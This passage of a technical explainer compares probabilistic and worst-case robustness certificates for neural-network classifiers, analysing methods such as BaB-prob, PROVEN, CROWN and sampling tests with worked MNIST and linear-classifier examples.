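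The method works much better with few inputs. On ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, Boetius and colleagues solved the problems from an earlier robustness study in 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for the earlier algorithm. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose the cuts more carefully, by sampling points near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs and fitting a regression tree whose branches become the cuts. On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian noise, this left between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability undecided, while a basic version that always halves the longest side reached the two-hour time limit on every network. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the undecided share ranged from 8% to 65%. Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge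 that the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

Box methods need less computation if they give up certainty. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) uses randomised decision trees to find boxes from samples, with a statistical guarantee that nearly all inputs in them have the desired output. Boetius and colleagues call such methods "probably sound" because their proofs have a small, known probability of being wrong.

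### Splitting on hidden units

Like the best worst-case verifiers, *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on the signs of hidden units' inputs instead of the ranges of pixels. Each case consists of the noisy images for which certain units have inputs of given signs. BaB-prob uses linear bounds on the margin and on those inputs to describe the case with linear inequalities in the pixels. One version of the inequalities gives a lower bound on the probability that a noisy image belongs to the case and is classified correctly, and another gives an upper bound. BaB-prob adds the bounds over all cases, then splits the case with the widest gap between its bounds. The lower and upper bounds are equal once the sign of every hidden unit's input is known in every case.

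A single split can increase the radius certified for random noise even when it doesn't increase the worst-case radius. On the two-pixel network, fixing the sign of z₁ leaves the worst-case radius at 0.667. But the linear bound, which was negative along a whole edge of the square before the split, is now negative only in a small triangle at the corner (r, r), for radii up to 1. The triangle covers (3r − 2)²/(6r²) of the square. This share reaches 10% at r = 0.899, whereas before the split the negative region reached 10% at r = 0.714.

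Fixing both signs makes the margin linear in every case, and the misclassified areas for r ≥ 1 are then easy to calculate:

| Case | Margin | Misclassified area |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs positive | 2 − 2x₁ | r² − 1 |
| Only z₁ positive | 2 − x₁ − x₂ | (r − 1)² |
| Only z₂ positive | 2 − x₁ + x₂ | (r − 1)² |
| Neither positive | 2 | 0 |

The areas add up to (3r − 1)(r − 1). Dividing by the area of the square, 4r², gives the exact failure probability used above and the exact radius of 1.224.

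The order of the splits matters on larger networks. One version of BaB-prob splits units layer by layer, so the input to each unit it splits is an exact linear function of the pixels. The other scores each unit by how much a split should improve the bound on the margin, and skips units whose linear bounds are too loose.

Wang and Tsiotras tested both versions on MNIST networks, using 30 correctly classified training images for each network. They checked whether, with at least 95% probability, the network scored the correct class above one randomly chosen rival, and allowed 120 seconds per image. The table shows the share of problems each method settled, whether the answer was yes or no. The convolutional networks have two hidden layers.

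| Network | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, layer order | BaB-prob, scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × [256] | 70% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 × [256] | 23% | 23% | 100% | 87% |
| 10 × [256] | 17% | 17% | 97% | 63% |
| 2 × [1024] | 67% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 × [1024] | 20% | 10% | 93% | 57% |
| 10 × [1024] | 7% | 7% | 57% | 20% |
| Convolutional, 8 channels | 97% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Convolutional, 32 channels | 23% | 0% | 53% | 83% |
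| Convolutional, 64 channels | 37% | 0% | 47% | 57% |

PROVEN's average time never exceeded 0.05 seconds, while BaB-prob took over a minute per image on the hardest networks. On ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, the ranking of the two splitting methods reversed, with PV settling 92% of the problems and BaB-prob 48%.

These success rates can't be converted into radii, because Wang and Tsiotras tested only one level of Gaussian noise, scaled so that a ball of radius 0.02 contains 99.7% of it. If they measured the ball by straight-line distance, as is usual for Gaussian noise, each pixel has a standard deviation of about 0.0007, or a sixth of one grey level. Every image in such a ball lies in the cube of radius 0.02, and the mean true radii that Bosman and colleagues measured on ordinary MNIST networks were all larger than 0.02. Most of the networks in the table would therefore probably classify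 nearly all of the noisy images correctly, so the differences between the columns reflect how well each method can prove this and reveal little about how much noise the networks can tolerate.

BaB-prob also relied on sampling in these experiments. Its bounds are certain if the probability that Gaussian noise satisfies each set of inequalities can be calculated, but this is slow in 784 dimensions. Wang and Tsiotras instead estimated each probability from 100,000 samples. They calculated the confidence in the final answer with Bernstein's inequality, which is similar to Hoeffding's but takes the variance into account. The confidence was above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the problems they settled. However, this calculation treats the final answer as a single test, although the program checks its estimates after every split, so it needs a correction for repeated tests, as bisection does.

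BaB-prob has only a small practical advantage over direct sampling when its certificate has an error probability β of about 0.0001. A sampling test that allows no failures can check the same 95% threshold with the same error using only 180 noisy images. It takes a fraction of a second and works on networks of any size. If BaB-prob calculated the probabilities exactly, it could eliminate β, which sampling cannot do.

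### Very small failure probabilities

Direct sampling becomes impractical when p is tiny. The zero-failure test needs about 11.5/p samples at β = 0.00001, so it would need more than 11 trillion for p = 10^−12. Webb and colleagues estimate such probabilities with adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones.

The method starts with 10,000 random images from the cube and keeps the 1,000 with the smallest margins, which are the closest to being misclassified. The largest margin among these becomes the threshold. The method then copies the kept images until there are 10,000 again and moves each copy through the cube in small random steps, rejecting any step that would raise the margin above the threshold. This spreads the images over the region below the threshold. The method repeats this process, lowering the threshold each time, until the threshold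 reaches zero.

Each round multiplies the estimated failure probability by about one tenth, so if the margin reaches zero after 12 rounds, the estimate is about 10^−12. With 1,000 steps per image in each round, this takes roughly 110 million runs of the network, about 1/100,000 of the number the zero-failure test would need.

Webb and colleagues first checked the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A complete verifier had already found that 172 of the network's 500 specified properties could fail. The splitting method found a failure for all 172 in runs of a few seconds, while direct sampling missed the eight rarest with 10 billion samples. They then tested an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 units under uniform noise. Wherever failures were common enough to count directly, the method's estimates closely matched the counts from 5 billion samples.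 On MNIST, the method needed about 250 steps per round for acceptable accuracy and 1,000 for high accuracy.

The result is an estimate with no guaranteed β. In theory it is unbiased if each round produces a perfect random sample from the region below the threshold, but copies that take too few steps stay close to their starting points. If the misclassified images lie in a small pocket that none of the copies reaches, the estimate can be much too low. Repeated runs could all miss the same pocket, so their agreement is only some evidence that the estimate is accurate. Searching over radii with this method can therefore estimate the radius for a very small p, but cannot certify it.

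If the network makes no errors in the cube, the threshold never reaches zero and the method would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the estimate falls below exp(−250), about 10^−109, and report a probability of zero. Even with so low a limit, a reported zero is far from a worst-case guarantee, because the volume of a 784-dimensional cube shrinks very quickly as its sides get shorter. A smaller cube inside the original, with sides 72% as long, has less than exp(−250) of the original's volume. The network could misclassify every image in that smaller cube, and even a correct estimate would be reported as zero.

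## How is the random-noise radius related to the worst-case radius?

The two radii are easiest to compare for a linear classifier, because simple formulas give both exactly and certification doesn't underestimate the true radius. The comparison applies to a network only to the extent that the network behaves like a linear classifier near the image.

### Both radii of a linear classifier

Suppose the margin against a rival is g(x) = w·x + b, with one weight per pixel, and the original image has a margin of m. As with a linear bound, the smallest margin in the cube is m − r‖w‖₁, so the worst-case radius is

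r_worst = m / ‖w‖₁.

Uniform noise has a variance of r²/3 at each pixel. The variances of independent terms add up, so the margin has a standard deviation of r‖w‖₂/√3. If many pixels have similar weights, the margin is close to normally distributed around m. A normal variable falls more than 3.09 standard deviations below its mean with probability 0.001, so at p = 0.001 the random-noise radius is

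r_random = √3·m / (3.09‖w‖₂).

Dividing one radius by the other gives

r_random / r_worst = (√3/3.09) · ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂.

If all 784 weights have equal size, ‖w‖₁ is 28 times ‖w‖₂, and the ratio of the random-noise radius to the worst-case radius is 28√3/3.09, or about 16. For example, if every weight is 0.05 or −0.05 and the margin is 2, the worst-case radius is 0.051 and the random-noise radius is 0.80. Both are the true values for the same classifier and image, so the sixteenfold difference is not due to the quality of a method.

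The margin cancels out of the ratio. An image close to the decision boundary has small radii of both kinds, but in the same proportion. The permitted failure probability does matter:

| p | Random-noise radius ÷ worst-case radius, 784 equal weights |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 72 |
| 0.1 | 38 |
| 0.01 | 21 |
| 0.001 | 16 |
| 10^−6 | 10 |
| 10^−12 | 7 |

For a linear classifier, the ratio is infinite at p = 0.5. Every noise pattern that lowers the margin has an opposite pattern that raises it by the same amount, so the classifier never misclassifies more than half of the cube, however large the cube is.

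### Uneven weights and shared noise

The factor of 28 is the largest possible for 784 pixels. A classifier that gives equal weight to 100 pixels and ignores the rest has a norm ratio of 10, and its random-noise radius at p = 0.001 is 5.6 times the worst-case one. If a classifier uses a single pixel, no changes can cancel and the normal approximation fails. The exact random-noise radius is then r_worst/(1 − 2p), which is 0.2% above the worst-case radius at p = 0.001.

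Franceschi and colleagues prove that if the weights point in a random direction, the norm ratio approaches 0.80√d as the number of pixels d grows. For MNIST the ratio is about 22, so the random-noise radius is 12.5 times the worst-case radius at p = 0.001.

Independent noise across pixels matters as much as even weights. Suppose a flickering lamp changes all pixels by the same random amount between −r and r, and all the weights have the same sign. The noise then has one dimension, and the random-noise radius is again only 0.2% larger than the worst-case radius.

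### From linear classifiers to flat boundaries

Franceschi and colleagues' main theorem covers linear classifiers with two classes and noise from several kinds of ball. For uniform noise in the infinity-norm ball, it states that

ζ₁(p) · ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ ≤ r_random / r_worst ≤ ζ₂(p) · ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂

whenever p is below a fixed threshold. The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on p but not on the image, the weights or the number of pixels. They contain universal constants without numerical values, and Weng and colleagues object that the bounds therefore can't serve as certificates.

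For a linear classifier under this noise, the missing lower constant follows from a bound on the failure probability. That probability is at most exp(−3m²/(2r²‖w‖₂²)), which is Hoeffding's bound with the actual variance of uniform noise in place of the largest possible variance. With 784 equal weights and p = 0.001, the ratio is therefore at least 13, not far below the approximate value of 16.

Weng and colleagues also object that the theory relies on unverifiable assumptions about decision boundaries, which is harder to answer. To cover networks, Franceschi and colleagues assume that the boundary is locally approximately flat, meaning that within some distance η of the image it lies between two parallel planes, one slightly nearer than the closest boundary point and one slightly farther. If the planes are at 1 − γ and 1 + γ times the worst-case radius, the theorem still holds with its lower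 limit multiplied by 1 − γ and its upper limit by 1 + γ. The gradient of the margin at the closest boundary point replaces the weights.

The boundary must be nearly flat over a large region, because η must be at least as large as the upper limit on the random-noise radius. If a network's true worst-case radius is 0.05 and the ratio is 16, the boundary must stay nearly flat out to 0.8. Proving this would mean verifying the network over much of the cube of radius 0.8, which is harder than the original problem.

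If the decision boundary isn't flat, the ratio can take any value from 1 upwards. Suppose a network classifies every point correctly inside the cube of radius 0.05 around an image and every point incorrectly outside it. Almost all the volume of a 784-dimensional cube lies close to its surface, so the random-noise radius at p = 0.001 exceeds 0.05 by about one part in a million. If a network's only errors were instead in a tiny region next to the image, its worst-case radius would be close to zero and its random-noise radius could be unlimited. Many pixels therefore produce a large ratio only if the boundary has a suitable shape.

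### How well the prediction fits real classifiers

Franceschi and colleagues tested their theory on a linear MNIST classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with 84% accuracy. For 1,000 test images, they searched for the smallest radius at which the classifier misclassified 1.5% of the noisy copies. A formula based on the worst-case radius and a single fitted constant, 0.72, closely matched these radii for every norm they tried.

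For the infinity norm, the fitted formula puts the random-noise radius at 0.41√d times the worst-case radius, or about 11 times on MNIST. Random weights would give a ratio of about 18 at the same failure rate. The trained weights are probably spread less evenly across the pixels than random ones, since pixels near the edge of a digit image are almost always black and carry little information. About 200 equally weighted pixels would give a ratio of 11.

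The same constant worked for VGG-19, a deep network that classifies photographs, on 200 images. Each image has about 150,000 pixel values, so the predicted ratio is near 160. The worst-case radii came from an attack, which can overestimate them, but the agreement is good evidence that the boundary is flat enough in most directions. In a further test on 8,000 photographs, most kept their label when their pixel values were rounded to 3 bits (eight levels), as the theory predicted.

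*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) offers more direct evidence from a neural network on MNIST, although it measures straight-line distance. In this study, an adversary chooses the worst change within a random subspace of m dimensions. If the boundary is flat, the distance to a misclassified image should be about √(d/m) times the worst-case distance. How evenly the weights are spread over the pixels no longer matters, because straight-line distance treats all directions alike.

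The rule was tested on 1,000 images with LeNet, a small convolutional network. When the adversary could use only a hundredth of the dimensions, the average distance was 10.5 times the worst-case distance, and the predicted factor was 10. The individual ratios had a standard deviation of about 3.4, so the rule predicts averages much better than it predicts results for single images. LeNet was not tested with a single random direction, where the predicted factor is 28.

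The proof by Fawzi and colleagues requires a much flatter boundary than anyone has confirmed. For a single random direction on MNIST, it requires that a ball with a radius more than 3,900 times the image's distance from the boundary can touch the boundary from either side without crossing it. Fawzi and colleagues could not measure curvature in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices. The boundary looked nearly flat in these slices, except at corners where a third class began.

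### What each guarantee implies

A worst-case certificate implies a random-noise certificate at the same radius, but for positive p, a random-noise certificate never implies a worst-case one, even at a much smaller radius.

Suppose a network has a random-noise certificate with p = 0.001 at a radius of 0.5. The cube of radius 0.495 around the same image contains only 0.04% of the larger cube's volume (0.99 to the power 784), which is less than the 0.1% the certificate allows to be misclassified. The network could therefore misclassify everything in the smaller cube, except a tiny region around the original image, and the certificate would still be true. An ordinary network is unlikely to behave this way.

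The same example shows that a random-noise certificate at one radius doesn't even imply one at a slightly smaller radius. Uniform noise of radius 0.495 would almost always cause an error in this network, while noise of radius 0.5 would cause one less than one time in a thousand.

### Failing at a small radius and passing at a larger one

A one-pixel example shows how the failure probability can fall as the noise radius r grows. The original image is at 0 on a line, and the classifier is wrong only between 0.1 and 0.2. At r = 0.2, uniform noise covers an interval of length 0.4, of which 0.1 is misclassified, so the failure probability is 25%. At r = 1, the interval has length 2 and the failure probability is 5%.

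If p is 10%, the classifier meets the guarantee at radii up to 0.125, fails it between 0.125 and 0.5, and meets it again from 0.5 upwards. The radius found by bisection therefore depends on the search range, even when the probabilities are exact. A search from 0 to 0.8 first tests 0.4, which fails, and returns about 0.125. A search from 0 to 1.2 first tests 0.6, which passes, and returns a radius close to 1.2.

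The definition of the radius matters in such cases too. Franceschi and colleagues define it as the smallest radius at which the failure probability reaches p, which gives a radius of 0.125 here. Anderson and Sojoudi look for the largest radius at which the probability is at most p, and no such largest radius exists in this example. The worst-case radius is unambiguously 0.1, because every larger interval contains the same errors.

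The two definitions agree if noise that changes the answer would still change it when scaled up. Linear classifiers meet this condition, so their failure probability never falls as the radius grows. Networks may not meet it, so their failure probability can fall, and the fall can be much steeper in higher dimensions. Once a 784-dimensional cube contains an entire misclassified pocket, increasing the radius by 1% reduces the pocket's share of the volume by a factor of about 2,400. Isolated pockets therefore have little effect on random-noise radii unless they are very large, whereas a single pocket can determine the worst-case radius.

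### The ceiling on worst-case radii

Images of two different digits can't both have worst-case certificates at radius 0.5, because the same mid-grey image is within 0.5 of both. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) gives 50% as the highest possible accuracy at this radius, which is the limit for two equally common classes. With ten equally common digits, the limit would be 10%.

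The ceiling is lower for images that are closer together. If D is the largest difference at any pixel between two images of different digits, their cubes meet once the two radii add up to D, so the sum of their worst-case radii must be below D. Since D is never more than 1, one image could have a radius of 0.9, but every image of another digit would then have a radius below 0.1. If no digit makes up more than half of a test set, one can pair off images of different digits, so the mean worst-case radius can't exceed 0.5.

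This limit applies to certificates that rule out all nine other digits. If a researcher certifies only that a 3 won't be classified as a 5 and that an 8 won't be classified as a 1, any label other than 5 or 1 for the grey image satisfies both certificates.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured D for MNIST by finding each image's nearest neighbour with a different label. The closest such pair of training images was 0.737 apart, and the closest such pair of one test and one training image was 0.812 apart. The average distance to the nearest neighbour with a different label was 0.990. The closest training pair can't both have radii above 0.369, but for a typical image the limit is close to 0.5. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found a smallest distance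 of 0.88 among 10,000 images. A larger collection has more pairs, so its smallest distance is likely to be lower.

These distances are large because they depend only on the pixel that differs most, and images of two different digits nearly always have some pixel that is almost white in one and almost black in the other. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) uses Euclidean distance to compare classes because the infinity-norm distance between images is almost always close to 1 and so does little to distinguish classes.

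Yang and colleagues prove that some classifier achieves the largest worst-case radius allowed by the closest two examples of different digits. It gives each image the label of the nearest known example. If examples of different digits are at least 2r apart, an image within r of a known 3 is at least r from every example of another digit, so the classifier can label it 3. For MNIST, this gives every training image a worst-case radius of about 0.368.

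The proof covers only the known examples. For a new image, the guaranteed radius is half the difference between its distance to the nearest example of another digit and its distance to the nearest example of its own. When Yang and colleagues assigned labels at random, the average distance from a test image to the nearest example with a different label fell from 0.990 to 0.904. Most images of the same digit have different labels under random assignment, so 0.904 is roughly the distance to the nearest image of any digit. Half the difference between 0.990 and 0.904 is about 0.04, which is no better than the radii of ordinary networks. The ceiling is the radius the data allow, and it may be far larger than a classifier can achieve by learning from 60,000 examples.

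### Why random noise has no ceiling at 0.5

*Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) proposes testing classifiers with random noise at a radius of half the smallest distance between classes, because a classifier can be both accurate and robust up to that distance. This is a sensible common standard, but random-noise radii can be much larger, because the cubes around two images from different classes may overlap as long as the noise rarely lands in the shared part.

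If two images differ by d_j at pixel j, their noise intervals at that pixel share a fraction 1 − |d_j|/(2r) of their length, provided that 2r is at least |d_j|. Multiplying these fractions over all pixels gives the share of each cube that lies in the other, which is at most

exp(−‖d‖₁/(2r)).

The smallest 1-norm distance that Risse and colleagues found between images of different digits was 19.16. At r = 1, which is twice the worst-case ceiling, the cubes around two images at least this far apart share at most 0.007% of their volume. A classifier could assign the shared region to either digit and still meet the random-noise guarantee for both images at p = 0.001.

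The overlap grows with the radius, so a limit exists for any p below 0.5. For this pair at p = 0.001, the limit is above 1.5. At p = 0.5 there is no limit, because a classifier can divide the overlap equally.

Anderson and Sojoudi certified mean random-noise radii above the worst-case ceiling. For their three ReLU networks with 1,024 units per layer, the means at p = 0.001 were between 0.57 and 0.65, using one randomly chosen rival per image. No worst-case method, however precise, could certify a mean that large against all nine rivals on the MNIST test set.

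## Why did a sampling method certify a radius nearly 50 times larger?

Anderson and Sojoudi used 14 pretrained, fully connected MNIST networks from Weng and colleagues' experiments. For each network, they took 10 random images, picked one random rival class for each image, and searched for the largest radius at which uniform noise passed their sampling test with β = 0.00001. They compared the average of the ten radii with the worst-case radius from CROWN and the random-noise radius from PROVEN. The results for four of the ReLU networks, with p = 0.001 for the random-noise radii, were as follows.

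| Network | CROWN | PROVEN | Sampling | Sampling ÷ PROVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × [20] | 0.02746 | 0.04864 | 0.35044 | 7 |
| 2 × [1024] | 0.03158 | about 0.056 | about 0.6 | about 11 |
| 3 × [1024] | 0.02397 | about 0.035 | about 0.6 | about 17 |
| 4 × [1024] | 0.00962 | 0.01289 | 0.56906 | 44 |

"Nearly 50 times larger" probably refers to the last row. The ratio was 63 for one network with tanh units, so the quoted ratio is neither the largest nor typical.

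Across the three wide networks, the sampled radius hardly changes as depth increases, while PROVEN's falls by more than three quarters. That fall is why the ratio of the sampled radius to PROVEN's grows from 11 to 44.

### PROVEN's gains over worst-case methods

PROVEN certified larger radii than worst-case certification, but the gain depended strongly on the linear bounds it used. Weng and colleagues ran it with bounds from Fast-Lin and with bounds from CROWN. The table gives the gain in radius at p = 0.0001, followed by PROVEN's radius with CROWN bounds at p = 0.0001 and at p = 0.95, where the certificate allows the network to be wrong 95% of the time.

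| Network | Gain over Fast-Lin | Gain over CROWN | Radius at p = 0.0001 | Radius at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × [20] | 61.4% | 78.9% | 0.04912 | 0.05307 |
| 3 × [20] | 26.7% | 71.2% | 0.03828 | 0.04009 |
| 2 × [1024] | 23.0% | 76.1% | 0.05560 | 0.05818 |
| 3 × [1024] | 8.2% | 47.1% | 0.03524 | 0.03601 |
| 4 × [1024] | 2.1% | 33.9% | 0.01288 | 0.01295 |

Better linear bounds thus help PROVEN by raising the worst-case radius and by letting the probabilistic radius exceed it by more. With tanh, sigmoid and arctan units, the gains over CROWN ranged from 9% to 33%. The conference version of the paper added convolutional networks, where Weng and colleagues found much larger gains. On a two-layer network with arctan units, the radius rose by a factor of 3.5, from 0.037 to 0.131. Weng and colleagues suggest that the gains shrink with depth because the linear bounds get looser and the variance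 grows.

The last two columns of the table show that the randomness of the noise is not the main limit on the method. On the 4 × [1024] network, raising the permitted failure probability from 0.0001 to 0.95 increases the radius by only 0.5%. The increase would be far larger if randomness were the main limit.

PROVEN's radius is limited by its condition, μ ≥ r‖a‖₂√(2 ln(1/p)), where μ is the linear function's value at the original image and p is the allowed failure rate. The right-hand side is never negative, so PROVEN can't certify a radius beyond the point where μ reaches zero, however large p is. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the exact distribution of the noise wouldn't remove this limit for any p below 0.5, because if μ is negative, symmetric noise makes the linear function negative at least half the time. On the 4 × [1024] network, an exact calculation could add only about 0.5%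 to PROVEN's radius, while the sampling method's radius is 44 times as large.

### How the linear bound fails

A later comparison makes it possible to watch this happen. Anderson and Sojoudi (2022), in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, fixed the radius and reported the margin that each method could guarantee, again averaged over 10 images with random rivals. PROVEN's guaranteed margin is

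μ − r‖a‖₂√(2 ln(1/p)).

Only the second term, the allowance for noise, depends on p. The difference between PROVEN's results at p = 0.001 and p = 0.25 therefore gives the size of that term, and adding it back gives μ. Here is the calculation for the 3 × [1024] ReLU network at p = 0.001.

| Radius | Linear function at the original image (μ) | Allowance for noise | PROVEN's guaranteed margin | Smallest sampled margin |
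|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69.8 | 1.0 | 68.9 | 36.9 |
| 0.024 | 46.6 | 2.5 | 44.1 | 36.0 |
| 0.05 | −104 | 7 | −111 | 34.3 |
| 0.1 | −716 | 14 | −729 | 31.1 |
| 0.5 | −6,818 | 54 | −6,872 | 6.9 |

(The results at p = 0.1 fit the same split almost exactly, which is a useful check on the arithmetic.)

At a radius of 0.05, the allowance for noise is 7, but the linear function is −104 at the original image, before any noise is added, even though the network's real margin there is positive. The whole deficit comes from the function's constant term, which has to cover the error of every undecided unit. Random changes to the pixels cancel out in a·x, but the constant is the same for every image in the cube, so averaging over the noise does not reduce it. PROVEN can benefit from the mildness of random noise only while the constant leaves the linear function positive at the original image.

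By contrast, the smallest sampled margin falls at a nearly constant rate, by about 64 per unit of radius between 0.01 and 0.1 and about 61 per unit between 0.1 and 0.5. For a linear classifier, it would fall along a straight line, apart from sampling variation. So on average over these images, the network responds to uniform noise much as a linear classifier would, even far beyond the radius where its linear relaxation has become useless. Extending the line gives a margin of zero at a radius of about 0.61, which agrees with the radii from the 2020 experiment.

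In the first row of the table, however, PROVEN guarantees a margin of about 69 for at least 99.9% of the noise, but the smallest sampled margin is about 37. The sampled margins change so little with radius that the average margin without noise must be below 40, so a correct bound on the same quantity couldn't be 69. The two columns must come from different images or rival classes, or one calculation must differ from its description. The other three ReLU networks in that comparison show the same discrepancy.

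This means the margins at small radii can't be used to rank the two methods, although Anderson and Sojoudi conclude from them that PROVEN's bound is tighter there. The comparison at large radii is less affected. If PROVEN's images simply had larger margins, they gave PROVEN an advantage, and using the same images for both would widen the gap between the methods.

### What Hoeffding's inequality costs

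In the 2020 experiment on random linear classifiers, the sampled radius was about 1.6 times PROVEN's at p = 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality is PROVEN's only source of looseness for these classifiers.

A short calculation predicts this figure. PROVEN requires the margin m to be at least 3.72r‖w‖₂, where w is the list of weights. The sampling test, with the minimum of 25,026 samples, has an even chance of passing when the true failure probability is about 0.00003. A normal variable falls that far below its mean, 4.03 standard deviations, with the same probability. Uniform noise gives the margin a standard deviation of r‖w‖₂/√3, so the sampling method typically needs

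m ≥ (4.03/√3)·r‖w‖₂ = 2.33r‖w‖₂.

The ratio of the two radii should therefore be 3.72/2.33, or 1.60. The same reasoning works for the other permitted failure probabilities.

| p | Samples | PROVEN needs m/(r‖w‖₂) of | Sampling needs about | Predicted ratio | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 25,026 | 3.72 | 2.33 | 1.60 | about 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 251 | 2.15 | 1.60 | 1.34 | about 1.35 |
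| 0.25 | 101 | 1.67 | 1.42 | 1.17 | about 1.2 |

The close agreement leaves little for other causes to explain. Neither method reaches the true random-noise radius on a linear classifier. At p = 0.001 the true requirement is 1.78r‖w‖₂, so the true radius is about 30% larger than the sampled one and about twice PROVEN's.

Failure rates measured on the MNIST networks are consistent with this explanation. Anderson and Sojoudi found that, at the radii certified for p = 0.001, the networks misclassified a fraction between 0 and 0.00006 of fresh noisy images. The predicted fraction, 0.00003, is in the middle of that range and far below the permitted 0.001.

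The 2022 paper repeated the linear experiment with 100 random classifiers, each with 50 inputs and 10 classes. At a radius of 0.1, PROVEN guaranteed an average margin of 1.40 and the sampling method 1.56. At 0.5, the margins were −1.06 and −0.29. Anderson and Sojoudi conclude that the two methods match closely and "succeed and fail to issue robustness certificates simultaneously". But they tested no radius between 0.1 and 0.5, where the methods differ. Linear interpolation puts the zero margin at a radius of about 0.33 for PROVEN and 0.44 for sampling, a ratio of 1.33, which matches the prediction for p = 0.1.

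Hoeffding's inequality loses a factor of 1.6, but it also makes PROVEN's formula valid for noise that moves each pixel by exactly r, up or down at random. On a linear classifier with that noise, the sampling method would need m ≥ 4.03r‖w‖₂ and would certify a radius about 8% smaller than PROVEN's. The sampling method's whole advantage in the linear case therefore comes from using the stated noise distribution instead of a bound that covers the worst one.

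### Splitting the ratio into its causes

On a network, how much each cause contributes to the gap depends on which one is removed first. Treating the noise perfectly would increase PROVEN's radius for the 4 × [1024] network by about 0.5%, because the linear bound still limits the radius. If the linear bound were first replaced with an exact one, and the network then behaved like the linear classifiers above, the radius would grow by a factor of about 28. Hoeffding's inequality would account for the remaining factor of 1.6. In either order, almost all of the 44-fold gap comes from the linear bound.

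The sampled radius is 59 times CROWN's, an even larger gap. This gap does include the difference between random noise and an adversary, and the true worst-case radius divides it into two parts. The first part, from CROWN's radius to the true one, is due to the error of the linear bounds. The second, from the true radius to the sampled one, reflects how much milder random noise is than an adversary, minus any radius lost because the test allows zero failures.

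The true radius is known for the small networks. Anderson and Sojoudi used mixed-integer programming to compute average worst-case radii of around 0.07 for both 2 × [20] and 3 × [20]. For 4 × [1024], the evidence in earlier sections only bounds the radius. Bosman and colleagues proved a mean radius of 0.073 against all nine rival classes on a network that appears to have the same design, and attacks against random rival classes needed changes averaging 0.130.

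| | 2 × [20] | 4 × [1024] |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN's radius | 0.027 | 0.0096 |
| True worst-case radius | about 0.07 | roughly 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Sampled random-noise radius | 0.350 | 0.569 |
| Factor from loose linear bounds | 2.5 | 8 to 14 |
| Factor from random noise | 5 | 4 to 8 |
| Sampled radius ÷ CROWN's | 13 | 59 |

The bracket for the larger network is rough because it combines different sets of images and possibly different weights, but it is narrow enough to support a conclusion. The factor from random noise is similar on both networks, while the factor from loose bounds is at least three times as large on the deeper one. Most of the increase from 13 to 59 is therefore due to the certification method and would disappear with an exact verifier.

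A factor of 5 for random noise is well below the 12 that 784 equally weighted pixels would give with the zero-failure test's 4.03 standard deviations. It corresponds to about 140 equally weighted pixels, not far from the 200 or so that fit Franceschi and colleagues' linear MNIST classifier.

The exact radius for 2 × [20] also shows how much PROVEN's linear bound reduces the radius it can certify. The exact radius is 0.07, larger than the 0.049 that PROVEN certifies against random noise. So a complete verifier would have given a better guarantee against random noise than PROVEN, which was designed for that purpose, and would have allowed no failures. Such verifiers were practical for networks of this size, but not for most of the others in the comparison.

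### Are the two certificates equivalent?

Only the sampled certificate can be false by chance, but this explains almost none of the difference in radius. Lowering β from one in 100,000 to one in a billion would raise the number of samples from 25,026 to about 43,400 and would shrink the radius on a linear classifier by only about 3%.

The use of a single random rival matters more, because switching to the closest rival may shrink the two methods' radii by different proportions. On the 4 × [1024] network, attacks needed about a third less change against the runner-up class than against a random rival, while Fast-Lin's radius was only about an eighth smaller. If the sampled radius shrank by a third and PROVEN's by an eighth, the ratio would drop from 44 to about 33. This is guesswork, but running both methods against all nine rivals would show the actual ratio.

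Noise of radius 0.57 also pushes many pixels outside the valid range of 0 to 1. A black pixel has an even chance of falling below 0, and a white one of rising above 1. Most of a digit image is pure black, so a large share of its pixels leave the range in nearly every sample. Weng and colleagues scale the pixels to run from −0.5 to 0.5, which shifts the range without changing its width, so the same problem occurs.

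Clipping the noisy pixels back to the valid range would remove half of the noise on a black pixel and reduce the noise's standard deviation by 44%. But the remaining changes would all be towards white, so they wouldn't cancel out between pixels, and the background would become lighter by an average of 0.14. Whether the certified radius would rise or fall depends on how the network responds to a uniformly lighter background, which the unclipped experiments didn't measure. PROVEN's radius of 0.013 also ignores clipping, but the effect at that scale is too small to matter.

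Random noise can cause errors at radii well below 0.57 on some MNIST classifiers. Weng and colleagues attacked convolutional networks with uniform noise, using up to 300,000 samples and counting an image as broken if any sample changed its label. At a radius of 0.2, they broke 15% of 100 images on a two-layer ReLU network, 53% on a three-layer one and 98% on a small residual network. These results don't contradict the sampled certificates, because the networks are different and a single error in so many samples is compatible with a failure probability far below 0.001. They do suggest that a mean radius of 0.57 should not be assumed for MNIST classifiers in general. The attack results are also hard to interpret, because the success rate doesn't rise steadily with the radius. On a two-layer tanh network, it rose from 83% at 0.20 to 91% at 0.25, then fell to 35% at 0.30.

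### A mislabelled column

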